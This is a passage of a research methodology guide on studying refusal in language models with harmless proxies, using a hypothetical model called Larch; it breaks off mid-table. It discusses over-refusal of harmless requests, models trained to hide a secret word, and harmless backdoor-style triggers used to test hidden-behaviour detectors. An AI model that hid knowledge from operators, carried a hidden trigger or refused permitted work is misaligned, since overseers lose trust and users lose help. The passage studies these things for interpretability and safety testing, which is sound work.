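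At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of each question. Li and colleagues also immediately removed any question that specialists flagged as sensitive. Two additional experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and lawyers reviewed the benchmark for compliance with US export controls.

Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information and kept them private to test whether the public questions were a good proxy for them. They compared accuracy on the two sets before and after unlearning, a form of training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Their method, CUT, pushed the model's activations on hazardous texts towards those of a novice while keeping its activations on ordinary texts close to the original.

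| Model | Public biology questions, before | Public biology questions, after | General knowledge, before | General knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 29.3% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 30.9% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Random guessing would answer 25 per cent of the questions correctly. Li and colleagues report that both models had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, before and after unlearning. They conclude that the public set is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

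The evidence has two weaknesses. With 122 questions and an accuracy of about 65 per cent, the margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points either way, so the test could miss a moderate difference between the sets. CUT also removed much of Zephyr-7B's introductory knowledge of virology, and a method that damages knowledge of a whole field will lower accuracy on both sets, even if the public questions are a poor guide to the dangerous details. A better test would compare many models with different strengths in biology, or use an unlearning method precise enough to leave introductory virology intact.

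This 2024 result covers two models and one unlearning method. It doesn't show that the public questions are still a good proxy for newer models, which may have learned the questions themselves. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the private questions, but those who hold them could publish each new model's accuracy on both sets without revealing any private questions.

WMDP keeps the subject matter and level of expertise of hazardous requests, but drops the most dangerous details and the request for help. Li and colleagues scored models by which of the four answer letters they rated most likely, so a model had no opportunity to refuse. The benchmark suits research on where a model stores hazardous knowledge and whether unlearning removes it, but is of little use for studying refusal. Li and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't prove a model is dangerous, because the model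 may be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan.

### Harmless behaviours trained into a model

Researchers can change the model instead of the prompts, giving it a harmless behaviour that resembles a harmful one. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a version of Taboo in which it gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, so nobody can find it by searching them.

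Cywiński and colleagues used a model that hides a word as a stand-in for one that hides something from its operators. They tried to uncover the word from the model's outputs alone and from its activations, and both approaches worked. To analyze the activations, they used sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts the activations of a middle layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. Because the researchers knew the word, they could check each guess, which is rarely possible when a model might be hiding something nobody has identified.

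If a method fails to find the word, the model may not have learned it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a check for this. The researchers asked each Taboo model to think of a word and give an obvious hint, and collected 1,000 replies per scenario. GPT-4 then rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each hint pointed to the intended word. For comparison, they gave the word directly to Gemma 2 9B, the model they had started from, and asked it for hints too.

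A trigger trained into a model can imitate a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. The Larch team might train a copy of Larch to end its reply with "The kettle is on" whenever the prompt contains the invented word "brindlefax". It would train a second copy on the same prompts, but with replies that leave out the phrase. Any method for detecting hidden triggers should flag the first copy but not the second. This test keeps the link between a condition and a behaviour, but is harmless because the phrase is of no use to anyone.

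Researchers can also train a model to refuse an innocuous subject. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse questions in mathematics or biology, where they could grade any answers against known solutions. The Larch team could choose gardening and use cooking questions of the same length and form as controls. It could then check whether its six heads also become active when the newly trained copy refuses gardening questions.

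In this design, the model still refuses requests based on their subject, but the requests are harmless and the refusal doesn't come from the developer's original safety training. The new refusal may therefore use different parts of the model, and narrow training can leave traces that ordinary training would not. The team can share every prompt and reply, but it needs to be more careful with the intervention. If the same heads produce both kinds of refusal, code that acts on refusals about gardening may also act on refusals of dangerous requests.

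### Matching the replacement to the question

| Research question | Replacement | Comparison to make | Are harmful prompts still necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the heads respond to alarming words? | Harmless requests with alarming words | The same kinds of request in neutral words | No |
| What causes over-refusal? | Harmless requests with alarming words | Requests the model refuses and similar ones it answers | No, but someone must check the labels |
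| Do the heads respond to harm when wording or topic stays the same? | Matched pairs | The two halves of each pair, plus harmless pairs that differ only in form | Yes, for one half of each pair |
| Does unlearning remove hazardous knowledge? | Questions near hazardous knowledge | Accuracy before and after, on hazardous and general subjects | Yes, a small private set to test the proxy |
| Can a method find a hidden behaviour? | A secret word or a harmless phrase with a trigger | A copy trained without the behaviour | No |
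| Which parts can produce a refusal, whatever the subject? | Trained refusal of an innocuous subject | Similar questions on a subject the model still answers | Yes, to extend the claim to dangerous requests |

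## When a harmless prompt gives the right answer about a harmful one

Suppose the Larch team finds that its six heads become active whenever Larch refuses a harmless question about killing the lights. To conclude that these heads also contribute when Larch refuses a dangerous request, the team needs three premises:

1. The proxy prompts engage the mechanism under study.
2. Nothing else about those prompts, such as their vocabulary, explains the response.
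3. The effect has the same sign and a similar size on harmful prompts.

If the harmless prompts engage a different mechanism from the harmful ones, the team has learned something about Larch but hasn't answered its question. If vocabulary explains the response, the heads may only detect the word "kill". If the size of the effect differs, the heads could strongly affect needless refusals but barely affect justified ones.

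The premise about sign and size looks much like the conclusion, but the argument isn't circular. The team can check the premise once on a small sample of harmful prompts, then rely on it in later experiments that use only the proxy. Because the premise needs that check, experiments on harmless prompts can't complete the argument by themselves.

### Refused, but not seen as harmful

Whether a refused harmless prompt engages the right mechanism depends on what the team is studying. Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models, scoring requests by how close they were to refused harmful requests and to accepted harmless ones. Their refused harmless prompts were XSTest questions, such as one about severing employment with a company.

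On average, these prompts resembled harmless requests at the last token of the instruction and resembled refused harmful requests at the last token of the chat template. The resemblance to refused requests began in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also examined the tokens just before and between these two positions. The end of the instruction was the only position where both refused harmless requests and answered harmful requests grouped by harmfulness in every model.

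Researchers can therefore use a harmless question that the model refuses in place of a harmful request when they study refusal, but not when they study how the model represents harm.

The pattern in the averages has many exceptions. Zhao and colleagues also used the score at the end of the instruction, averaged over all layers, to classify single prompts as harmful or harmless.

| Model | Refused harmless prompts classified correctly | Answered harmful prompts classified correctly |
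|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 | 91.6% | 54.6% |

In Llama 3, about one in five refused harmless prompts looked harmful by this measure, so a team can't assume that every over-refusal occurs without perceived harm.

### A question that reverses the answer

Closeness between activations is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two representations have different effects. They computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from those at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one to the activations for harmless requests could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals in up to 94 per cent of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100 per cent, but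 the harmfulness direction worked much less well in the other two models.

Since both directions can cause refusals, they can't be told apart by refusals alone. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A model that takes the request to be harmful should then give the agreeable answer, "Certainly", while one that merely tends to refuse should say "No".

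With harmless requests, the models normally answered "No". When the researchers added the harmfulness direction, the answers began to change to "Certainly". With the refusal direction, the answers mostly stayed at "No". When there was no added question, the harmfulness direction made models refuse. Treating the request as harmful would explain both effects of the harmfulness direction, while a general push towards agreement is hard to square with the refusals.

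The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence. "No" is itself a typical refusal word, so the direction may have made that word more likely regardless of the model's assessment of the request. The researchers also applied the two directions differently. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to all tokens because it had little effect when added to the request alone. They also had to word the question differently for different models, since some answered the original request instead.

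A more serious objection is that activations at the last token of the instruction may reflect that token rather than the request's harmfulness. In the data of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84 per cent of harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19 per cent of harmless ones. In 71 of 75 training runs, this final token explained where a request fell along the harmfulness direction. The same problem could affect the grouping that Zhao and colleagues found. XSTest's questions end in question marks, while AdvBench's commands often have no final punctuation, so punctuation could place refused XSTest questions nearer to the harmless group. Punctuation would not easily explain the answers to the added question, because a direction that represented only missing punctuation should not make a model answer that a request could cause harm. A team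 that reads activations at this position should still give all its prompts the same final token.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal with results from a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The harmfulness direction and the change in activations that accompanied refusal were nearly perpendicular at every layer, with cosine similarities between -0.10 and 0.10. Harmful and harmless requests differed most in layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing into the late layers. Activation vectors generally get longer in later layers, which may partly explain this growth, but the low cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length.

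Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. They show that models can represent harmfulness separately from refusal, but not that all models do or that each representation is confined to one token.

### Why another study found an overlap

In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained probes on 100 malicious prompts and 100 everyday instructions, then applied them to 100 over-refusal prompts from OR-Bench. In three chat models of seven to eight billion parameters, the probes classified the OR-Bench prompts much like malicious ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to tell the two apart.

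Where the probes read the input could explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues read the last token, which is the end of the template if they used one. In the other study, refused harmless prompts also resembled harmful ones at the end of the template. Zhang and colleagues had also removed any everyday instructions that a model might refuse, so if the models refused most of the malicious prompts, the probes could have learned to detect refusal while appearing to detect malice.

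But the way the prompts were made could explain the result just as well. OR-Bench created its prompts by rewriting harmful requests, so they are closer in topic to the malicious prompts than to everyday instructions. A probe that had learned to recognise topics would give the same result at any position.

Token position clearly matters in the data of Zhao and colleagues, who kept the prompts, models and scoring the same and changed only which token they read. This doesn't prove that position explains the result of Zhang and colleagues, who read only one position. A better test would be to train probes at both positions and apply them to OR-Bench prompts that the model refuses and ones that it answers. The probe at the end of the template would be detecting refusal if it flagged only the refused prompts, and topic or vocabulary if it flagged both kinds.

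Both studies also forced every prompt into one of two groups, which can mislead. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks that involved alarming text, such as translating a violent sentence. In the middle layers, the representations of refused translations lay close to those of answered translations, and the same was true of sentiment analyses. With only two groups, a translation that is far from both is still assigned to the nearer one. A refused harmless prompt may therefore seem to resemble harmful requests only because it resembles everyday instructions even less.

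Maskey and colleagues also compared two directions, both starting from harmless tasks that the model answered. One led to harmless tasks it refused, and the other to harmful requests it refused. The directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41 in layer 17, so the two kinds of refusal overlapped only partly. However, all 48 over-refusals in the main dataset came from translation and sentiment analysis, and two tasks are too few to support a general claim about tasks.

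On the available evidence, when a model refuses a harmless prompt, it uses part of the same mechanism it uses to refuse harmful ones. This overlap is enough to make refused harmless prompts useful, but a team would have to measure the overlap in its own model.

### Probes that learn the form of a request

Even if a proxy engages the right mechanism, the measurement may pick up something else. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes that had been reported to detect malicious requests almost perfectly. They trained such probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy exceeded 98 per cent when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

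A simpler classifier that only counted words and short word sequences in the prompt did nearly as well as the probes, with most of its accuracies above 95 per cent. This doesn't prove that the probes used the same cues, but it shows that the datasets were too easy to test whether the probes recognised harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the first layer also reached 97.9 per cent, before the model had done much computation.

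The researchers then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For instance, a request for instructions on making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe that recognised harm should have classified these cleaned prompts as harmless. Finally, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts to change their form but not their meaning. The table gives the results for prompts from AdvBench.

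| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned and paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Llama probe classified nearly 80 per cent of the cleaned prompts as malicious, although they asked for nothing harmful. Most of these errors disappeared when the form of the prompts changed. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions, which suggests that they relied on alarming words as well as form.

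The recovery after paraphrasing could also have occurred because GPT-4o gave the prompts a general machine-written style that resembled the harmless training data. To rule this out, one could paraphrase the original malicious prompts in the same way and check that the probe still flags them.

Reliance on form could also explain why some probes did far worse than chance on new datasets. A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on malicious prompts from ForbiddenQuestions and harmless ones from Alpaca detected only 7.5 per cent of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 15.2 per cent of those in AdvBench. If it had learned to classify questions as malicious and commands as harmless, it would misclassify most malicious commands.

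The failure was in the probes, not the language models. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models correctly identified 96.5 to 99.8 per cent of the malicious prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench as unsafe. The experiments show that a probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without using the model's representation of harmfulness, so they don't conflict with the claim that models have one.

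Zhao and colleagues saw a related failure in their own harmfulness score. In Qwen2, it detected only 37 per cent of the violent texts in a content-moderation dataset, few of which were clear instructions. After they added some texts from that dataset to the harmful examples, it detected 88 per cent.

Agreement between a proxy and a harmful prompt can therefore mislead the Larch team. If both are questions with alarming words, a measurement that responds only to form or vocabulary will give similar results for both and make the proxy look valid. The team needs harmful requests in neutral language as well as the alarming but harmless questions that Larch answers. If the six heads take part in refusal, they should still respond to the neutrally worded requests that Larch refuses.

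### The size of the effect

A harmless proxy can engage the right mechanism and still give the wrong effect size. Maskey and colleagues found that the same intervention changed the refusal rate for harmless tasks only two thirds as much, in percentage points, as the rate for harmful requests. A study of only the harmless tasks would have got the direction of the effect right but underestimated its size by a third. The two groups started from different refusal rates, and relative to those rates the underestimate was about a fifth. The result comes from single runs on one model, so it's better evidence that such gaps occur than of how large they usually are.

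The gap may also depend on the kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for several categories of harmful request. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. So a proxy for refusal is more likely to work across topics than a proxy for perceived harm. If the Larch team studies how its model represents harm, it may need a separate check for each category.

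### Traces of narrow training

Behaviours that researchers train into a model, such as hiding a secret word, can be misleading in another way. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 specially trained models built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Six of the 33 played the Taboo game described in the previous section, and others had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes.

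The researchers ran each trained model and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the special training. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's, averaged the differences over all passages and converted the results into tokens. At the most revealing of the five positions, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were still related to the special training, depending on the type of training and the model. For a model trained on cake baking, the top token was "Culinary".

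They then gave these results to an AI agent that could also send each model up to five prompts. The agent identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent without the results succeeded for only 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions a little by representing cakes all the time. The broader training that turns a language model into a chat model left few or no traces.

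This weakens the test in which the Larch team trains a copy to say "The kettle is on" after the word "brindlefax". A detection method might pass by detecting that the copy's activations are always related to kettles, without finding the trigger. It would then miss a hidden trigger that a model had acquired in ordinary training. The second copy, trained without the phrase, doesn't solve this because its activations won't contain the kettle trace. The team could add a third copy that says the phrase as often as the first but at random. A method that detects triggers should flag only the first copy.

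The Larch team can also mix unrelated text into the training data. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, even one unrelated example for every ten special ones substantially reduced the traces. With equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the intended false facts less well, so the team would have to check that its copy still responds to the trigger.

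Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, argue for studying behaviours that arise in ordinary training instead. They examined OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after a training stage that used 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They used activations to compare the change in the model's replies with the difference between the two replies in each pair. This uncovered an unplanned weakness in how the model handled some harmful requests. When they retrained the model without the 30,000 pairs that best matched the weakness, it showed the weakness 63 per cent less often. When they kept those pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected replies, the reduction was 78 per cent.

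Such a case avoids the artefacts of narrow training, and the retraining gives good evidence of its cause. But the behaviour is harmful, so it can't serve as a harmless proxy. The same analysis also found two harmless changes after the training stage. OLMo 2 put section titles in bold and gave longer replies to short greetings. A method for finding unplanned behaviours could start with these changes, since they arose in the same training and researchers can publish every example. Few developers release the training data and intermediate versions that this kind of study needs.

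### Checking a proxy before relying on it

The Larch team can test a proxy in four steps:

1. Fix the prediction. Write down the claim, the proxy, the expected sign and minimum size of the effect, and the largest acceptable gap between harmless and harmful prompts.
2. Run the experiment on the proxy, with controls for vocabulary and form.
3. Repeat it on a small, existing public set of harmful prompts without generating answers.
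4. Report the gap and its uncertainty, whether or not the proxy passed.

The third step is possible because a model computes its activations and the probabilities for the first token before it writes anything. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) uses these probabilities for a refusal score:

R = mean log-probability of refusal words − mean log-probability of compliance words.

Typical words are "Sorry" for refusal and "Sure" for compliance. The score describes how a reply is likely to begin, not whether the finished reply would be safe, but that is enough to compare two sets of prompts.

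Suppose the team wants to know whether refused harmless questions can stand in for refused harmful prompts when it studies its six heads. It copies the heads' outputs from a refused prompt into the run of an ordinary question that Larch answers, and measures the rise in R. It does this with 100 refused harmless questions and with 100 refused prompts from a public harmful set. In each case, it subtracts the rise it gets with randomly chosen heads. The team tests only for increases in refusal, and Larch never answers a harmful prompt.

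The plan requires R to rise by at least 1.0 on the harmless proxy questions, and this rise to differ by no more than 0.5 from the rise on the harmful prompts. The team finds an average rise of 2.2 for the harmless questions and 2.0 for the harmful prompts. With natural logarithms, a rise of 2.0 makes refusal words about seven times as likely relative to compliance words. Copying from questions that contain alarming words but that the model answers raises R by only 0.3, so vocabulary explains little of the effect.

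The gap, harmful minus harmless, is −0.2. If the rises in each group have a standard deviation of 1.0, the 95 per cent confidence interval is

−0.2 ± 1.96 · √(1/100 + 1/100) = −0.2 ± 0.28,

or −0.48 to 0.08. The whole interval lies within the permitted range, so the proxy passes. With only 25 prompts in each group, the interval would run from −0.75 to 0.35. The difference would still not be statistically significant, but the true gap could be too large. The team should therefore ask whether the data rule out a large gap, not merely whether they fail to detect one.

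### When the proxy fails

Now suppose the team uses the same harmless questions to study how Larch represents harm. The team reads activations at the end of the instruction, using the same final token for all prompts. It then applies the score of Zhao and colleagues, which is positive for requests closer to the refused harmful group. The plan predicts a positive average for the refused harmless questions, within 0.10 of the average for harmful prompts. The team finds −0.12 for the harmless questions and 0.21 for the harmful ones. The prediction has the wrong sign, and collecting more prompts won't fix it, because Larch refuses these questions without representing them as harmful.

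A proxy can also hide a real effect. The team might train a copy of Larch to refuse gardening questions, then insert the heads' outputs from those refusals into the retrained model's ordinary runs. If R rises by only 0.3, the team might wrongly conclude that the six heads hardly matter. But R rises by 2.0 for harmful prompts in the original Larch, which shows that the new training created a different route to refusal.

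| Claim to test | Proxy | Result on proxy | Result on harmful prompts | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heads contribute to refusal | Refused harmless questions | 2.2 | 2.0 | −0.2 | Passes |
| The heads contribute to refusal | Refused gardening questions in a trained copy | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | Fails |
| Larch represents the request as harmful | Refused harmless questions | −0.12 | 0.21 | 0.33 | Fails |

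The proxy that passed is valid only for this version of Larch, this intervention and the kinds of harm in the public set. If the 100 harmful prompts cover ten categories equally, each category has only ten prompts, and the margin of error for comparing one category with all the harmless questions is about 0.65. The team would then detect only large failures in a single category. Larch's developer may also have trained it to refuse prompts from well-known public sets, which could make its refusals unusually strong. Testing a second public set, preferably one released after Larch, would show whether the gap depends on prompts Larch may have seen in training.

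## Measuring refusal without producing harmful answers

In the proxy check, the Larch team used harmful prompts, but Larch never answered one because the team read only the probabilities of the first token. Researchers can study many questions about refusal mechanisms this way. To test whether six heads push Larch towards refusing, the team needs to know how likely Larch is to refuse, not what its answer would contain. Researchers need harmful text mainly when they are studying the answer itself, for example to see whether it contains usable instructions.

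### A score from the first token

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) defines a score that requires no generated text. Researchers list the tokens with which a model tends to open a refusal, and add up their probabilities at the start of the reply:

P = Σ p(t), for every token t in the list.

The score is the log-odds of P:

S = ln(P / (1 − P)).

When S = 0, the model is as likely to produce a token from the list as one outside it. The score R in the previous section averages log-probabilities over two lists, so one very unlikely word can pull an average down. In S, an unlikely word adds little to the sum, and researchers don't need a list of compliance words.

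The following values for Larch are invented.

| Run | "I" | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Harmless question | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.04 | −3.18 |
| Harmless question, with the heads' outputs copied from the dangerous request | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.85 |

The intervention raises S by 2.33, but Larch would probably still begin its reply with an ordinary word such as "Here", so a team that counted only refusals would see no effect on this question.

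### Where the score fails

The word "I" can begin a refusal ("I can't help with that") or an answer ("I can explain that"). Scoring a whole phrase reduces this ambiguity. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) multiplies successive token probabilities to get the probability of each phrase in a list, then sums the results. If "I" has a probability of 0.60 and "cannot" follows it with a probability of 0.05, "I cannot" has a probability of only 0.03. The researcher supplies the phrases, so the model writes nothing. But the list includes "No,", which also begins correct answers to many harmless questions.

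Even when most refusals open with the same phrase, the probability of that phrase may predict refusal only moderately well. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" to predict refusals by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The phrase opened about 88 per cent of the model's refusals, yet the score reached an AUROC of only 0.764. A randomly chosen refused prompt therefore scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one about three-quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing. They also report very low log-probabilities for prompts that the model refused, and one of their thresholds for separating refusal from compliance was −27.95, a probability below one in a trillion. Such low values are hard to reconcile with a phrase that opens most refusals. An error in the chat template or the token position could explain them,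 so the result may understate how well such scores can work.

Some replies begin like an answer but end in a refusal, or the reverse. Larch might write "Thank you for asking, this is an important subject" and then decline, so the refusal would get a low score. It might also write a sympathetic "I'm sorry" and then give a helpful answer. The team can look for both patterns by letting Larch answer harmless questions in full and comparing the replies with their scores.

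Models that write out their reasoning before answering pose another difficulty, because their first token begins the reasoning and not the answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined prompts that one such model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In many cases, the outcome seemed largely settled after the first sentence of reasoning. The first token may be too early to measure refusal, but waiting for the final answer means generating a long text that may itself contain harmful material.

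### Stopping as soon as the model does not refuse

A team can also generate the reply one token at a time and stop once it no longer looks like a refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) compiled lists of refusal openings for seven models and compared the reply so far with the model's list after every token. For example, the software continues after "I", which begins many refusals on the list, but stops at "I can explain", which begins none. The system then discards these tokens and starts a new reply, but a researcher could instead record "not refused" and end the run there, usually before the model has written anything harmful.

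The check mistook at most 1.9 per cent of non-refusals for refusals. Its rate of missed refusals is harder to determine because the full system, which preserved 98.3 per cent of refusals on average, gave every missed prompt a second reply that could also be a refusal. The check misses refusals that follow a polite opening. Howard and colleagues add that a refusal under greedy decoding doesn't always recur when the software picks tokens at random, so researchers should report a separate refusal rate for each decoding setting.

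A variant uses a classifier to predict refusal from activations at the last token of the prompt. This is fast, but the Larch team shouldn't use it as its measure of refusal, because the team would then be explaining one set of activations by another without establishing what Larch does.

### Grading a written reply

Other methods need at least part of a reply. Phrase matching looks for stock apologies, a trained classifier assigns labels it learned from examples, and a language-model judge follows written grading instructions. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, compared such methods on replies to XSTest prompts. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of labelled refusals that are real) and recall (the share of real refusals that the method finds):

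F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives F1 as a percentage. It isn't comparable with the AUROC in the first row.

| Method | What the model has to write | Result for refusal | Known or likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "I can't" | Nothing | AUROC 0.764 | Misses late refusals and other openings |
| Phrase matching | The opening, or the whole reply | F1 71.0 | Misses unusual wording; counts sympathetic apologies |
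| Trained classifier (WildGuard) | A reply | F1 92.8 | May fail on replies unlike its training data |
| Language-model judge (GPT-4) | A reply | F1 98.1 | Varies with instructions and version; may decline to grade harmful text |

Training a classifier specifically for refusal doesn't guarantee a high score, since another such classifier reached only 74.3. WildGuard had an advantage in this comparison because Rao and colleagues modelled some of its training prompts on XSTest's ten categories. Newer judges may do better than this version of GPT-4, but phrase lists still have the same weakness. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that its phrase detector missed most soft refusals, in which a model declines indirectly.

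### Why refusal and harm need separate labels

If someone asks how to kill a Python process, the reply will be harmless whether the model answers or refuses. A grader that labels only harm therefore can't detect over-refusal. When the request is harmful, a reply can also refuse but still include harmful information, or try to answer without including any.

| | Nothing harmful in the reply | Something harmful in the reply |
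|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | "I can't help with that" | Declines, but reveals part of the answer |
| Model does not refuse | Repeats the question or misunderstands it | Gives the requested help |

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) measured both refusal and harm. They gave all of XSTest's harmless and harmful prompts to Olmo-3-7B, a base model (one without chat training). The model wrote eight replies to each prompt, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. WildGuard then labelled refusal and harm separately for each pair of prompt and reply.

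In the baseline condition, the model refused 56 per cent of harmful requests. WildGuard labelled 62 per cent of the remaining replies as harmful, which is 27 per cent of all replies. About 17 per cent of replies were neither refusals nor harmful. Counting these as harmful would have raised the harmful rate from 27 to 44 per cent, while counting them as refusals would have raised the refusal rate from 56 to 73 per cent.

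No fixed factor converts the non-refusal rate into the rate of harmful replies. In another condition, the model tended to reason about the request first, and only 1 per cent of its non-refusing replies were harmful. The harm label is also broad, because it includes replies that only begin to comply or that only repeat the request. A chat model such as Larch may also produce fewer irrelevant replies than a base model, which would bring the two rates closer together.

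People label refusal more reliably than harm. When three annotators labelled the same replies for Rao and colleagues, their agreement was 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for harm on Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. A team that only needs to know whether Larch refused does not have to label harm.

### How far to trust a judge

In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), three commercial models graded replies from 15 conversations on a scale from 1 (hard refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The judges disagreed mostly over whether a refusal was hard or soft. One reply scored 1, 2 and 1 because one judge assessed it as acknowledging the context of the request before declining. A study that measures only whether the model refused can merge hard and soft refusals, which would remove most of this disagreement. All three judges agreed on the four replies that complied in detail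 or in full.

However, Owiredu-Ashley compared the judges only with one another, so the study can't show how often they were right. The same three models had written the replies, so each judge graded some of its own. Owiredu-Ashley considers the sample too small to establish whether this affected the scores.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels for 6,642 replies. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than guessing. One judge correctly labelled about 45 per cent of one model's replies to plainly worded requests and about 58 per cent of another's. Agreement between judges was not a reliable sign of accuracy either, because for several kinds of request they were nearly unanimous but usually wrong.

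People labelled only replies that a fifth automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals, so these results don't mean that judges fail on half of all replies. For example, a judge that classified 900 plain refusals and half of 100 doubtful replies correctly would be 95 per cent accurate overall, but an audit of the doubtful replies alone would find 50 per cent accuracy. The human labels also measured willingness to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore reflect a different definition of harm.

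Other recent comparisons are more favourable. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, a judge and a human labelled 185 replies with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 for refusal and 0.86 for unsafe compliance. Two judges from different companies agreed on unsafe compliance in 95.2 per cent of 250 replies, but their kappa was only 0.67 because so few replies were unsafe that they would have agreed on about 85 per cent by chance. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared severity scores from 1 to 5 on a sample of 80 items. For reasoning texts, a judge and a person gave the same score 84.7 per cent of the time, while two people did so 80.9 per cent of the time.

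A judge's published accuracy may therefore not apply to Larch. The team should label a random sample of Larch's replies by hand, without seeing the judge's labels, and report agreement with the judge separately for refusal and harm. The sample must include replies that the judge did not flag, or the team can't estimate how many refusals or harmful replies it missed.

### How many prompts a refusal rate needs

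Even with perfect labels, a refusal rate from a few prompts is imprecise. If Larch refuses 27 of 30 prompts, the usual formula gives 90 per cent plus or minus 10.7 points, so the interval extends beyond 100 per cent. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate p from n independent prompts, it is

(p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence.

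| Refusals | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 74% to 97% |
| 270 of 300 | 90% | 86% to 93% |

With 30 prompts, the team couldn't distinguish a model that refuses three quarters of such requests from one that refuses nearly all of them. Using ten times as many prompts would make the confidence interval about a third as wide.

Ten replies to each of 30 prompts are not equivalent to 300 prompts, because replies to the same prompt tend to agree. With m replies to each of k prompts and a correlation of ρ between replies to the same prompt, the effective sample size is

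n_eff = k · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.8, the 300 replies provide about as much information as 37 independent ones. For a fixed number of runs, new prompts usually add more information than repeated replies to the same prompts.

The interval also leaves out grading errors. If Larch really refuses 90 per cent of requests, and the grader finds 95 per cent of refusals but also counts 10 per cent of other replies as refusals, the expected measured rate is 0.95 · 0.90 + 0.10 · 0.10, or 86.5 per cent. Adding prompts would narrow the interval around 86.5 per cent without correcting the error.

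### When the model has to write

Some studies have to generate replies to harmful requests, for instance because refusals often come late in the reply. The precautions below are based on methods reported in published studies and on common practice, not on formal published guidance.

| Precaution | How the Larch team could apply it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Short output limit | Stop at the shortest length that still captures late refusals | Reported practice: Howard and colleagues stopped at 128 tokens |
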